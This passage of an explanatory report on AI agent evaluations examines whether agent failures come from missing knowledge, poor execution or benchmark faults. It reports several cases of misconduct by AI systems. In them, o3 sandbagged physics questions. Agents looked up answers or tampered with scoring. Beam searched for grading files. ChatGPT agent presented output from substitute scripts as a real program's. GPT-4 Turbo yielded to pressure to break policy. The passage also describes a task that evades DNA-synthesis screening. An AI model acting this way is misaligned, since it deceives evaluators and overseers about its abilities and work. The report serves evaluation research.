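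The longer lists added 144 tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt, far less text than usually causes problems for models. They also led the model to write 1.42 times as much, so it may have misread the lists or made mistakes in its longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect, and the request for more values accounted for much of the rest. Some of that model's long runs gave no readable answer, but even if those had all been correct, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points.

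Qwen3-8B could also do the later steps. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate returned to its short-task level. Its failure on those steps in the full task might have looked like a lack of skill.

An evaluator who tests each stage of a harmful task separately may therefore overestimate how often an agent would complete the whole task, even after multiplying the stages' success rates. The separate tests could still be a good guide to what the model can contribute if a person gives it one stage at a time.

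### Holding execution constant

The reverse experiment gives every model the same help with execution and compares their judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI research. The model being evaluated, the Researcher, chooses experiments and draws conclusions from the results, but it cannot write or run the code. A separate agent, the Coder, does that and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.

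The benchmark has eight open-ended machine learning problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline. A model's score measures how efficiently it uses computing time relative to that baseline, so a score of 2 means it reached the same result in half the computing time.

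GPT-4 scored 0.03, OpenAI's first reasoning model o1 scored 0.07, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4 did very badly even though a far better programmer carried out its ideas, so weak coding cannot explain its score. It resembles agent B, which a partner could barely help by fixing slips. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data, not as a failure.

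The transcripts show more specific weaknesses in Claude Fable 5.1's judgement. It rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real, whereas the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that. A more capable Coder wouldn't correct this weakness unless it also questioned the Researcher's conclusions.

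Splitting the work might have hidden some of the models' ability, because the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the work split, a difference well within the noise. Since the Coder was also Opus 4.8, the comparison doesn't show how much a better programmer would have helped.

The design also does not remove every general agent weakness. A Researcher has to remember earlier results and ration its budget over up to 120 hours, so a low score could come from lost context or poor long-term planning as well as poor scientific judgement. Scores may also depend on feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's score on them fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

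### How far the toy results carry over

The running-sum experiment shows that a model can fail at execution even when it is given all the knowledge and the plan, but not that any particular failure at a harmful task happened for this reason. An agent that fails a virology task had to supply both itself, and either could have been wrong.

Toy tasks could exaggerate execution problems, since an agent with a calculator and a file for notes would have little trouble with a running sum, and real software often returns an error message when a command is wrong. But real tasks also have many possible actions and more than one workable plan, which gives an agent other ways to fail. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task "necessary, but not sufficient" for carrying out long real-world tasks. "Knowledge" is also much simpler in their experiment than in virology, where an expert's judgement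 may be impossible to write down in a prompt.

Some evidence comes from questions that do require expertise. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected difficult science questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The questions were unrelated, so a mistake on one didn't make the others wrong. The drop was much smaller in a test that didn't select for reliably solved questions, from 89.5% to 88.7% with six questions per prompt.

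This did not happen with short factual questions. Li and colleagues argue that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains more questions, which mostly hurts performance on those that need long reasoning. That can't fully explain Zhao's results, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step when the chain of calculations was longer.

The evidence for more realistic agents comes from reading failed runs rather than from controlled experiments. Sinha and colleagues searched failures annotated by other researchers for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks.

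*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis projects, attributes 52% of the turns GPT-5.4 got wrong, and up to 69% for the other models, to forgotten information, mishandled intermediate results or errors inherited from earlier turns. An AI model assigned these labels, and people audited them. None of these benchmarks covers virology or network security, where missing knowledge could account for a much larger share of failures.

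## Knowledge-test scores compared with agent success

Developers often test a model's knowledge of virology or network security separately from its ability to carry out tasks in those fields as an agent. A model can do well on the questions and badly on the tasks for many reasons, including missing knowledge, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model knows enough but can't execute.

### Beam's biology scores

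Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives knowledge-test and agent-task scores for the same 13 open models, including the company's own model, Beam. All the tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation.

Four of them consist of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) does the same for pathogens that could be used as weapons, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge. In these three tests, each question gives the model a list of statements, usually four to ten, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. World-Class Biology (WCB) asks for free-form answers to research problems, which a jury of three AI models grades.

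The two agent tasks come from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to test biology and software skills together. In Fragment Design, the agent writes code to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. In Screening Evasion, the agent tries to disguise a sequence from the safety checks that suppliers run on orders. Reflection AI gave each model three attempts at ten sequences per task. Automatic checks decided whether a Fragment Design attempt passed, and the jury scored Screening Evasion.

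| Test | Type | Beam's score | Beam's rank out of 13 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | Questions | 61.0% | 1 | 61.0% |
| VCT | Questions | 52.0% | 3 (tied) | 56.4% |
| MBCT | Questions | 48.5% | 8 | 59.3% |
| WCB | Questions | 37.9% | 8 | 47.9% |
| Fragment Design | Agent task | 82.1% | 11 | 100% |
| Screening Evasion | Agent task | 27.9% | 11 | 46.2% |

Beam came first on one of the two pathogen tests and tied for third on the other, but it came eleventh on both agent tasks. Some details suggest an execution deficit. Beam solved all ten Fragment Design problems at least once, so its failures were inconsistent. Two of its 30 attempts ran out of time after it repeatedly called a tool with the wrong arguments. Reflection AI excluded those two attempts from the score, which removed the clearest execution failures. If they had counted as failures, Beam would have scored 77%.

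But the pathogen tests are a poor measure of the knowledge Fragment Design requires, because they cover laboratory work and the task is mostly DNA design and programming. Beam ranked only eighth on MBCT, which is closer in subject to the task. Its first place on HPCT also means little, since the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other.

The Screening Evasion scores are harder to interpret. Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best attempt at each sequence. The company attributed the uneven results mainly to Beam choosing and executing strategies inconsistently. Poor choices of strategy could come from gaps in biology knowledge or from weak planning. Beam also often assumed that the graders would not test whether its plan worked, which is a mistake about the evaluation rather than about biology.

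The percentages can't be meaningfully subtracted from one another. Beam's score was 30 points higher on Fragment Design than on VCT, which doesn't show that it executes better than it knows. VCT counts a question as correct only if the model judges every statement correctly, so a model that judges each of six statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 53% of the time (0.9^6).

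### A large gap with flawless execution

Suppose a model answers 90% of the items on a tax-law test correctly, and an agent built on it prepares tax returns that each depend on ten of those items. If the items are independent, the agent has all the knowledge it needs for only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the returns. With flawless execution, it would still complete only 35% of them correctly, and the whole 55-point gap between its test score and its success rate would come from missing knowledge.

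A model that knew every item but handled each of the ten correctly only 90% of the time would also finish 35% of the returns. An evaluator therefore can't infer the cause from the size of the gap.

The evaluator should compare the agent's success rate with 35%, not 90%. If the agent finished 20% of the returns, poor execution might explain the drop from 35%. But if the model really knew only 85% of the items, missing knowledge alone would lower its success rate to 20% (0.85^10).

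Few knowledge tests are precise enough to settle this. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points. A model that knows 84% of the items should finish 17% of the returns, while one that knows 96% should finish 66%.

The items may not be independent, either. A model might know all the rules for 90% of countries and none for the rest. It could then finish up to 90% of the returns with the same test score.

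### Other reasons for a gap

Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model would know during a task, where it has no list of options. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), all the models tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert on multiple-choice questions about practical know-how. OpenAI also converted 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. On these, every model scored below the median expert. The two sets contain different questions, so format may not fully explain the difference in scores.

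Leaked answers can also inflate a score. OpenAI previously reported that a version of its o3 model with web browsing scored 43% on the short-answer questions, but that score fell after the company did more to remove contamination (answers the model could find online). Agent tasks can also leak answers. Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain grading criteria but found nothing that helped.

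A knowledge test might also miss the practical details that decide whether a task succeeds. Seven experts each spent three to five hours testing a version of ChatGPT agent without its usual refusals. They rated it about as good as a subject-matter expert at tasks such as retrieving and troubleshooting protocols, but found that it also gave incorrect details that could set back people with some experience by months. Laboratory trials with novices test more directly whether such advice helps.

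The same experts rated ChatGPT agent lower on tasks that required it to act, such as operating biological design software. OpenAI suggested that incomplete responses and technical glitches may have lowered the ratings. The comparison is useful because the same people judged the same model on both kinds of work, but the tasks differed and the ratings were subjective.

SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent show that an agent's results can vary widely within one subject. The agent got a perfect score on Fragment Design in nearly every run, but it failed the VCT questions that SecureBio had selected because o3 usually got them wrong. In another task, it couldn't install a protein design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Because the installation failed, that run didn't test whether the model knew how to use the program.

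Software problems can also lower knowledge scores. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent on HPCT and MBCT questions, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long searches. Its scores fell below o3's. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have concluded that the newer system knew less biology.

Refusals can shift the two scores in different directions. Reflection AI counted refusals on VCT, HPCT and MBCT as wrong answers, which lowers a cautious model's knowledge score. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals from their agent scores. In their results, Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect Fragment Design score even though it refused more than half of the attempts. It refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, so it has no score there.

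The two groups also scored Fragment Design differently. Liu and colleagues gave an answer partial credit for each criterion it met, while Reflection AI required an answer to meet all of them. The same model behaviour could therefore produce a much smaller gap under one rule than under the other.

People also show a gap between knowledge and task success. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience and had used Python for at least two years. The biologists averaged 0.33 out of 1 on Fragment Design, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96. Some of the biologists' errors were in biology, but others were in programming, and an expert would normally use dedicated design software for this task. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the biologists know less biology than the model.

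In the same study, o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a laboratory robot to do a routine DNA assembly. The scripts often contained mistakes, such as a wrong equipment name, but the model consistently fixed each one in one try after a human assistant passed on the exact error messages. All three experiments succeeded, a better success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, even though it could. If so, its failures in simulation don't show that it lacked the biological knowledge needed for the assembly.

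### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's cyber evaluations of o3 and ChatGPT agent had no written knowledge test. The closest comparison is between short capture-the-flag challenges and longer attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that o3 solved 59% of professional-level challenges with 12 attempts at each. It completed neither of two simulated attacks unaided, although OpenAI described the steps of the larger one as known attack patterns.

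The 59% reflects more than knowledge, because the challenges also require an agent to operate tools. OpenAI attributed o3's improvement over earlier models to better tool use and better use of long runs. Allowing 12 attempts also raises the score. If every challenge were equally hard, an agent that succeeded on only about 7% of attempts would solve 59% of the challenges at least once. A longer attack, by contrast, needs several steps to go right in the same run.

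More recent models show a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, released in 2026, two of the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not independently carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. A model that succeeds at some parts of an attack may still not know how to do the others.

A poor agent score may also reflect a model's trouble with the tools in a particular test. The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and found that an early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added ways to recover from errors before recording their results. They still warned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many evaluations.

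### Working code, rejected research

In the opposite pattern, an agent does the technical work but fails because of poor judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

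The agents reviewed the literature, debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to patch one bug in the scaffold, but the agents did all the engineering the research required. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and one treated the failure of a few methods as evidence that no method would work. The AI reviewers they had access to raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research.

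Missing knowledge explains only part of this result. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring problems: poor judgement about what was publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drifting away from instructions. The last two are general weaknesses of agents. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit. A person could easily have corrected the page count, but that would not have made the research convincing.

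The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, and most of the problems recurred, so a fault in the first scaffold is a less likely explanation. Still, the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions. The researchers also disagreed about whether the main problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

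Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found a similar weakness with a more measurable goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Two newer models that already knew about the technique did better but still did not fully solve the task, so knowing the idea was not enough. Their improvement can't be credited to that knowledge alone, since they were also newer.

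On a harmful task, an agent with this profile would resemble agent B, which gains more from an expert partner than from a partner who only fixes slips.

### A fair comparison

To compare knowledge with execution, the knowledge test must cover the same steps as the agent task. Questions about growing viruses can't show whether Beam knew how to divide a DNA sequence. An evaluator would need to list everything the agent has to know for each task, then test the same version of the model on all of it, with the same access to reference material. Free-form questions would prevent the model from picking the answer from a list. The evaluator should also record refusals separately in both tests.

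Evaluators should then match the results task by task, because an average doesn't show which tasks the model knew enough to complete. For example, a test might use 100 tax returns that each require ten items of knowledge. The model answers all ten questions correctly for 35 returns, and the agent completes 20 of those. The other 15 are the failures most likely to reflect an execution deficit. For the remaining 65 returns, the model lacked at least one item, so missing knowledge could explain a failure. If the agent completed some of these anyway, it may have worked out the missing item during the run or guessed correctly.

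Even a test matched in this way can overestimate how much of its knowledge a model will use, because a question can remind it of something it would otherwise overlook. An agent that leaves the overnight rest out of a baking schedule might answer correctly when asked how long the dough should rest. A fairer question would describe the dough after mixing and ask what to do next.

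## What run transcripts show about causes of failure

The transcript of a run sometimes shows what went wrong, which test scores can't do. In 2024 METR proposed rules for sorting the failures that evaluators find in transcripts into three kinds, mostly by how easily an evaluator could fix them.

A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on almost any task, such as repairing a bug or training the model a little more. A bug might cut off part of the task instructions, or the agent might refuse on ethical grounds or wait for an approval that nobody is there to give. A real failure has no obvious fix. METR's examples include misunderstanding a difficult technical concept and struggling to use information from earlier in the run. A trade-off is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may make the agent worse at others. If an agent runs out of budget because it checks every step, the evaluator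 could tell it to check less, but it might then miss errors on tasks where checking matters.

METR gives two criteria for identifying spurious failures that come from an agent's disposition, meaning its habits and assumptions. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions but has no expertise in the subject should be able to detect and correct the failure. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when an agent always assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

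The partner who rescued most of agent A's runs fits METR's description of this person. A run that failed only because of mistakes that pass the test is poor evidence that the model couldn't help a novice.

But METR categorizes failures by what evaluators can fix, and a partner can fix others. METR classes forgetting the goal as a real failure because no obvious change to the model or scaffold prevents it, but a partner can remind the agent of the goal. A partner can also repeat earlier information that the agent has lost, if they kept a note of it.

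The categories don't separate missing knowledge from poor execution either. METR counts a failure as spurious if the agent lacked a fact that helps with nearly every task, such as today's date or how its tools work. An evaluator can put such facts in every prompt. Lacking a fact that only one task requires counts as a real failure. In the table below, only the second column comes from METR.

| Failure | METR's category | What the agent lacked | Could a partner without expertise fix it? |
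|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | Spurious | Willingness | Only by getting around the refusal |
| Doesn't know today's date | Spurious | A general fact | Yes |
| Forgets the goal | Real | Reliable execution | Yes |
| Loses an earlier result | Real | Reliable execution | Usually, from notes or the transcript |
| Abandons an approach too early | Trade-off | Persistence or judgement | Only if they can tell that the approach is promising |
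| Misunderstands a technical concept | Real | Domain competence | No |

METR described its rules as reasoned guesses. It had not yet used them for a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. Testing the rules would require fixing failures of each kind and measuring which fixes carry over to new tasks. The large transcript studies since then have mostly counted failures instead.

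### Refusing and giving up

In its study of capture-the-flag runs, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the agent had stopped trying in many failed runs. Each model attempted each task ten times. The researchers read a sample of transcripts of failed runs, then used keywords and another AI model to search for the problems they had noticed.

A model labelled B4 refused outright in about 30% of its runs. It often typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

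Other agents started work and later gave up. On ten tasks that no model solved, three of the older models used 20% to 60% of their messages to write that the task was impossible with the information provided, ask for more information, or tell the user what to do. Agents tended to write long messages of this kind where they had stopped calling tools. When an agent replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent it a prompt to continue. These repeated prompts used up the agent's budget and filled its context.

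An agent working alone gets no credit if it stops and writes instructions for the user. But a person could follow those instructions, and if the instructions were correct, the agent would have provided uplift in a run that the evaluator scored as a failure. The study didn't check whether they were correct.

Giving up can also be a sign of missing knowledge, because an agent may stop when it runs out of ideas. One agent ended a long attempt by saying that it had no access to the program files it needed. That message alone isn't enough to tell whether the files were missing, which would mean the task was broken, or the agent had overlooked them.

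UK AISI said it was unclear whether the models would have solved more tasks without these problems, although B4 might have done much better. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never wrote that a task was impossible or asked for help, yet each failed all ten attempts at 45% of the tasks. Giving up therefore explains very little of these two models' failure. Refusals might explain more, since one of the two refused in 10% of its attempts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

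That model also left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty, so its transcripts show the commands and their output, but often not why the model chose those commands. The AI model that searched the transcripts did not read the agents' hidden reasoning, so it could have missed evidence of what they knew.

### Errors in runs that succeed

An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared agents on nine benchmarks and used an AI model to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of them: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers).

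On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they succeeded at the task. An evaluator therefore learns almost nothing from finding a tool error in a failed run on these benchmarks, and learns more from checking whether the agent recovered. Across the three benchmarks, agents that fixed a tool error or a missed instruction partway through were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Agents that checked their answers, for instance by writing tests for their code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed.

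These correlations don't show that the other runs would have succeeded with better error correction. A model that knows more about a subject may also be better at noticing when a result looks wrong. If so, missing knowledge would be part of the reason that errors went uncorrected.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent also ran into at least one problem with its environment that it had not caused, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a code library it couldn't load. A capable person might have restarted the browser or found the file elsewhere, so such a failure can still reveal a weakness in the agent. But some obstacles would have stopped anyone working under the same restrictions.

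On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. Some of these violations came from conflicting instructions rather than carelessness. AssistantBench required a blank answer when agents couldn't find the information, but the scaffold gave them a different way to signal this. Some agents therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which a human reader would have understood but the benchmark scored as wrong.

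### When the test is wrong

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which transcripts had revealed misleading scores. Some scores were too high, because agents had looked up the answers or tampered with the scoring. The paper groups the causes of scores that were too low under four headings:

| Cause of a low score | Example |
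|---|---|
| Sandbagging | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would count against it |
| Environmental barriers | Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| Grading errors | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a set of METR's tasks by 16% |
| Refusals scored as failures | Models declined tasks, or stopped working on them without explanation |

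The paper also lists tool-use errors under environmental barriers and says they "account for upwards of 50% of failed tasks" in many evaluations. That figure is probably too high, because tool errors are also common in successful runs.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four principles that would help evaluators avoid this kind of mistake. Evaluators should first decide what they want to establish, because a single example can prove that an agent took a dangerous action, but not that some habit lowers its score. They should make sure the transcript contains everything needed to answer the question, including the full instructions. They should define each label precisely and have people check the labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the definitions. They should also compare how often a label occurs in failed and successful runs, and avoid claims about causes unless they have run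 an experiment.

The researchers then applied the principles to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The score is the chance that an agent completes a task on all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. Thirteen models averaged 20.8%.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks among those that almost every agent failed and those where more capable agents did worse than weaker ones. AI models then reviewed the transcripts, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. The answer key contradicted the airline's policy in nine, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in another eight. For example, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin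 changed only the price. On the 25 sound tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

These two averages imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. An agent that knew and followed the airline's policy perfectly would still have failed the tasks whose answer key contradicted that policy. Benchmark error is a third possible cause of failure, besides missing knowledge and poor execution. A human partner would have nothing to fix in such a run, and the failure wouldn't occur outside the test.

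Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail will raise the average, so the result depends on whether those tasks were faulty or just hard. A separate review by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on this list, so most of the faults don't depend on one group's judgement. The higher score doesn't show that agents could have completed corrected versions of the faulty tasks, because nobody tested that. Benchmark error also can't explain the failures on the sound tasks, where the average chance of five successes in a row was still well below a half.

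Outsiders could find the faults in τ-Bench because its tasks and answers are public. They can't check a private set of cyber tasks, such as the one UK AISI used, this way. The software that runs a benchmark can also contain errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four errors in agent evaluation software, three of them in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues had built partly to eliminate common bugs. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed all three.

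Even on sound tasks, agents with similar scores can fail for different reasons. In 13 of the 25 tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same score on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A supervisor whose only job was to approve refunds and upgrades would probably have helped GPT-4 Turbo much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

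### Planning, memory and action errors

Other researchers have tried to classify the mistakes made by agents that do keep working on long tasks. Their results depend heavily on what they count and how they define their categories.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer in controlled increments. For web browsing and operating-system work, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had always completed in a first round of testing, then added intermediate steps or combined several tasks into one. If an agent can do three tasks separately but fails when they are combined, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The argument is weaker for tasks with added steps, which might require knowledge that the original tasks didn't. It is also weaker for Claude Sonnet 4, the other model they tested, because they chose the starting tasks based on GPT-5-mini's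 results.

Success fell sharply as tasks got longer. In a simulation where the agent planned the movements of two robot arms, the GPT-5 models succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 7% on the longest. An AI model sorted the failures from all the experiments into seven categories. Problems that arise during a run made up 72.5% of failures. These were trouble with the environment, misread instructions, planning errors and accumulated mistakes. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions.

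Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted individual mistakes instead of failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Human annotators marked the wrong steps in software engineering and computer-use transcripts. An AI model sorted the 6,967 mistakes into ten families and classified each as a new error or a consequence of an earlier one.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that were fresh errors |
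|---|---|---|
| Action (e.g. invalid or repeated commands) | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |
| Five other families | 12.0% | 19% to 68% |

Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of the first mistakes in each run, and action errors only 24%. Most of the action errors followed from something that had gone wrong earlier, so simply counting errors would wrongly suggest that these agents were mainly clumsy with commands.

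This matters for predicting how much a partner could help. A novice can see that the computer has rejected a command, but a partner may need to know the subject to see that the whole approach can't work or that the agent has misdiagnosed a fault. In those cases, correcting the commands would leave the original mistake in place.

A partner might also have trouble noticing the mistake. When no error message pointed to it, the agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. About 84% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so someone checking only the end of the run would often have found nothing wrong. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators could not identify a single decisive mistake.

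Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed an incorrect one. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in their running-sum experiment, which would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult stretch of the task. Unlike that experiment, these transcripts can't separate the two explanations.

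Feedback from the environment seemed to strongly affect whether agents recovered from mistakes. Software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but 72% of them still solved the task because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as provisional because the samples were small. If it holds, a partner who can tell the agent whether a step worked may help even without knowing how to do the step.

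The two studies seem to disagree about memory. Wang and colleagues consider memory limits and forgotten constraints to be among the main obstacles on long tasks, while Rahman and colleagues classify only 1.2% of mistakes as memory errors. Much of the difference may come from how Rahman and colleagues categorize mistakes. They count failing to use information gathered earlier as a reasoning error, and ignoring a constraint or drifting off the task as a planning error. All three could be examples of lost context, so the 1.2% figure is weak evidence that agents rarely forget things.

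### A missing category

Neither study has a category for missing domain knowledge, so we can't conclude from their figures that it is rare. The most common single mistake in Rahman and colleagues' data was choosing an approach that could not achieve the goal. An agent might do that because it planned carelessly or because it lacked the subject knowledge to see why the approach would fail. False assumptions and invented facts could have either cause too. The tasks also came from fields such as programming, in which language models are unusually knowledgeable. In virology, the same mistakes might more often come from missing knowledge.

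Judging the plan separately from its execution can help narrow down the cause of a failure. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) does this, and treats a good plan followed by a failed run as a sign of an execution problem. A bad plan is harder to interpret. The benchmark classifies missing constraints and invalid tool choices as planning deficits, but an agent could make either mistake because it doesn't understand the task's subject.

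*PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents that must find the right tools in a large collection. Agents often made some progress, then drifted away from a workable route and never returned to it, even though they had already retrieved tools that would have helped. A lack of tools therefore doesn't explain these failures, but the agents may not have recognised which tools they needed.

Poor execution is clearest when the agent writes down the right answer and then fails to use it. One web task in Wang and colleagues' study included reporting the total of a customer's latest cancelled order. The agent opened the order page, found the total of $365.42, and wrote that it would report the figure after visiting the video games section. It never reported it, and the run ended at the 60-step limit.

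## How reliably a failure can be traced to its cause

Most failed runs contain several mistakes, so an evaluator has to work out which ones caused the failure. The most visible mistake is often only a symptom. For example, an agent planning a delivery might misread a map early on, and the error might only become apparent forty steps later, when the van reaches a closed bridge. Shah (2026) likewise says in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided to do so.

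The first mistake in a run may not be the cause of the failure, because the agent may have recovered from it. A run may also contain several mistakes that would each have ruined it. If the agent misread the map and also booked the van for the wrong day, reading the map correctly would not have saved the delivery. METR's failure categories only help once the evaluator has found the mistake that caused the run to fail.

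### Naming the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can find the decisive mistake in a log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task (one might plan while another browses the web). A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 logs.

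The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time worked best for naming the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

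The methods did better in aggregate. For the system with the most logs, all three correctly identified which agent made the largest number of decisive mistakes. An automated judge may therefore be a fair guide to which component fails most often, even if its explanation of any single run is unreliable.

### Whether people agree

GPT-4o is an old model, but its low score was also partly due to problems with the labels. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labels and considered 14 doubtful. In seven of these, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the system had restarted with a new plan during the run, so each attempt could have its own decisive mistake. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

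People agree more readily on whether a step is wrong than on whether it caused the failure. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently labelled each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed on 89.1%. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

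*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is often reasonable. The study's three experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect a system to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code. AI models did much better when they could give several answers and the experts' different views all counted, but giving several answers also gives a model more chances to match a label.

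Labelling rules can also influence the conclusions. Fan and colleagues found many more wrong steps in failed runs than in successful ones, and concluded that failures come from an accumulation of mistakes rather than a single one. But their rule marks every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it, so a single early mistake could produce the same pattern.

### Root causes and long searches

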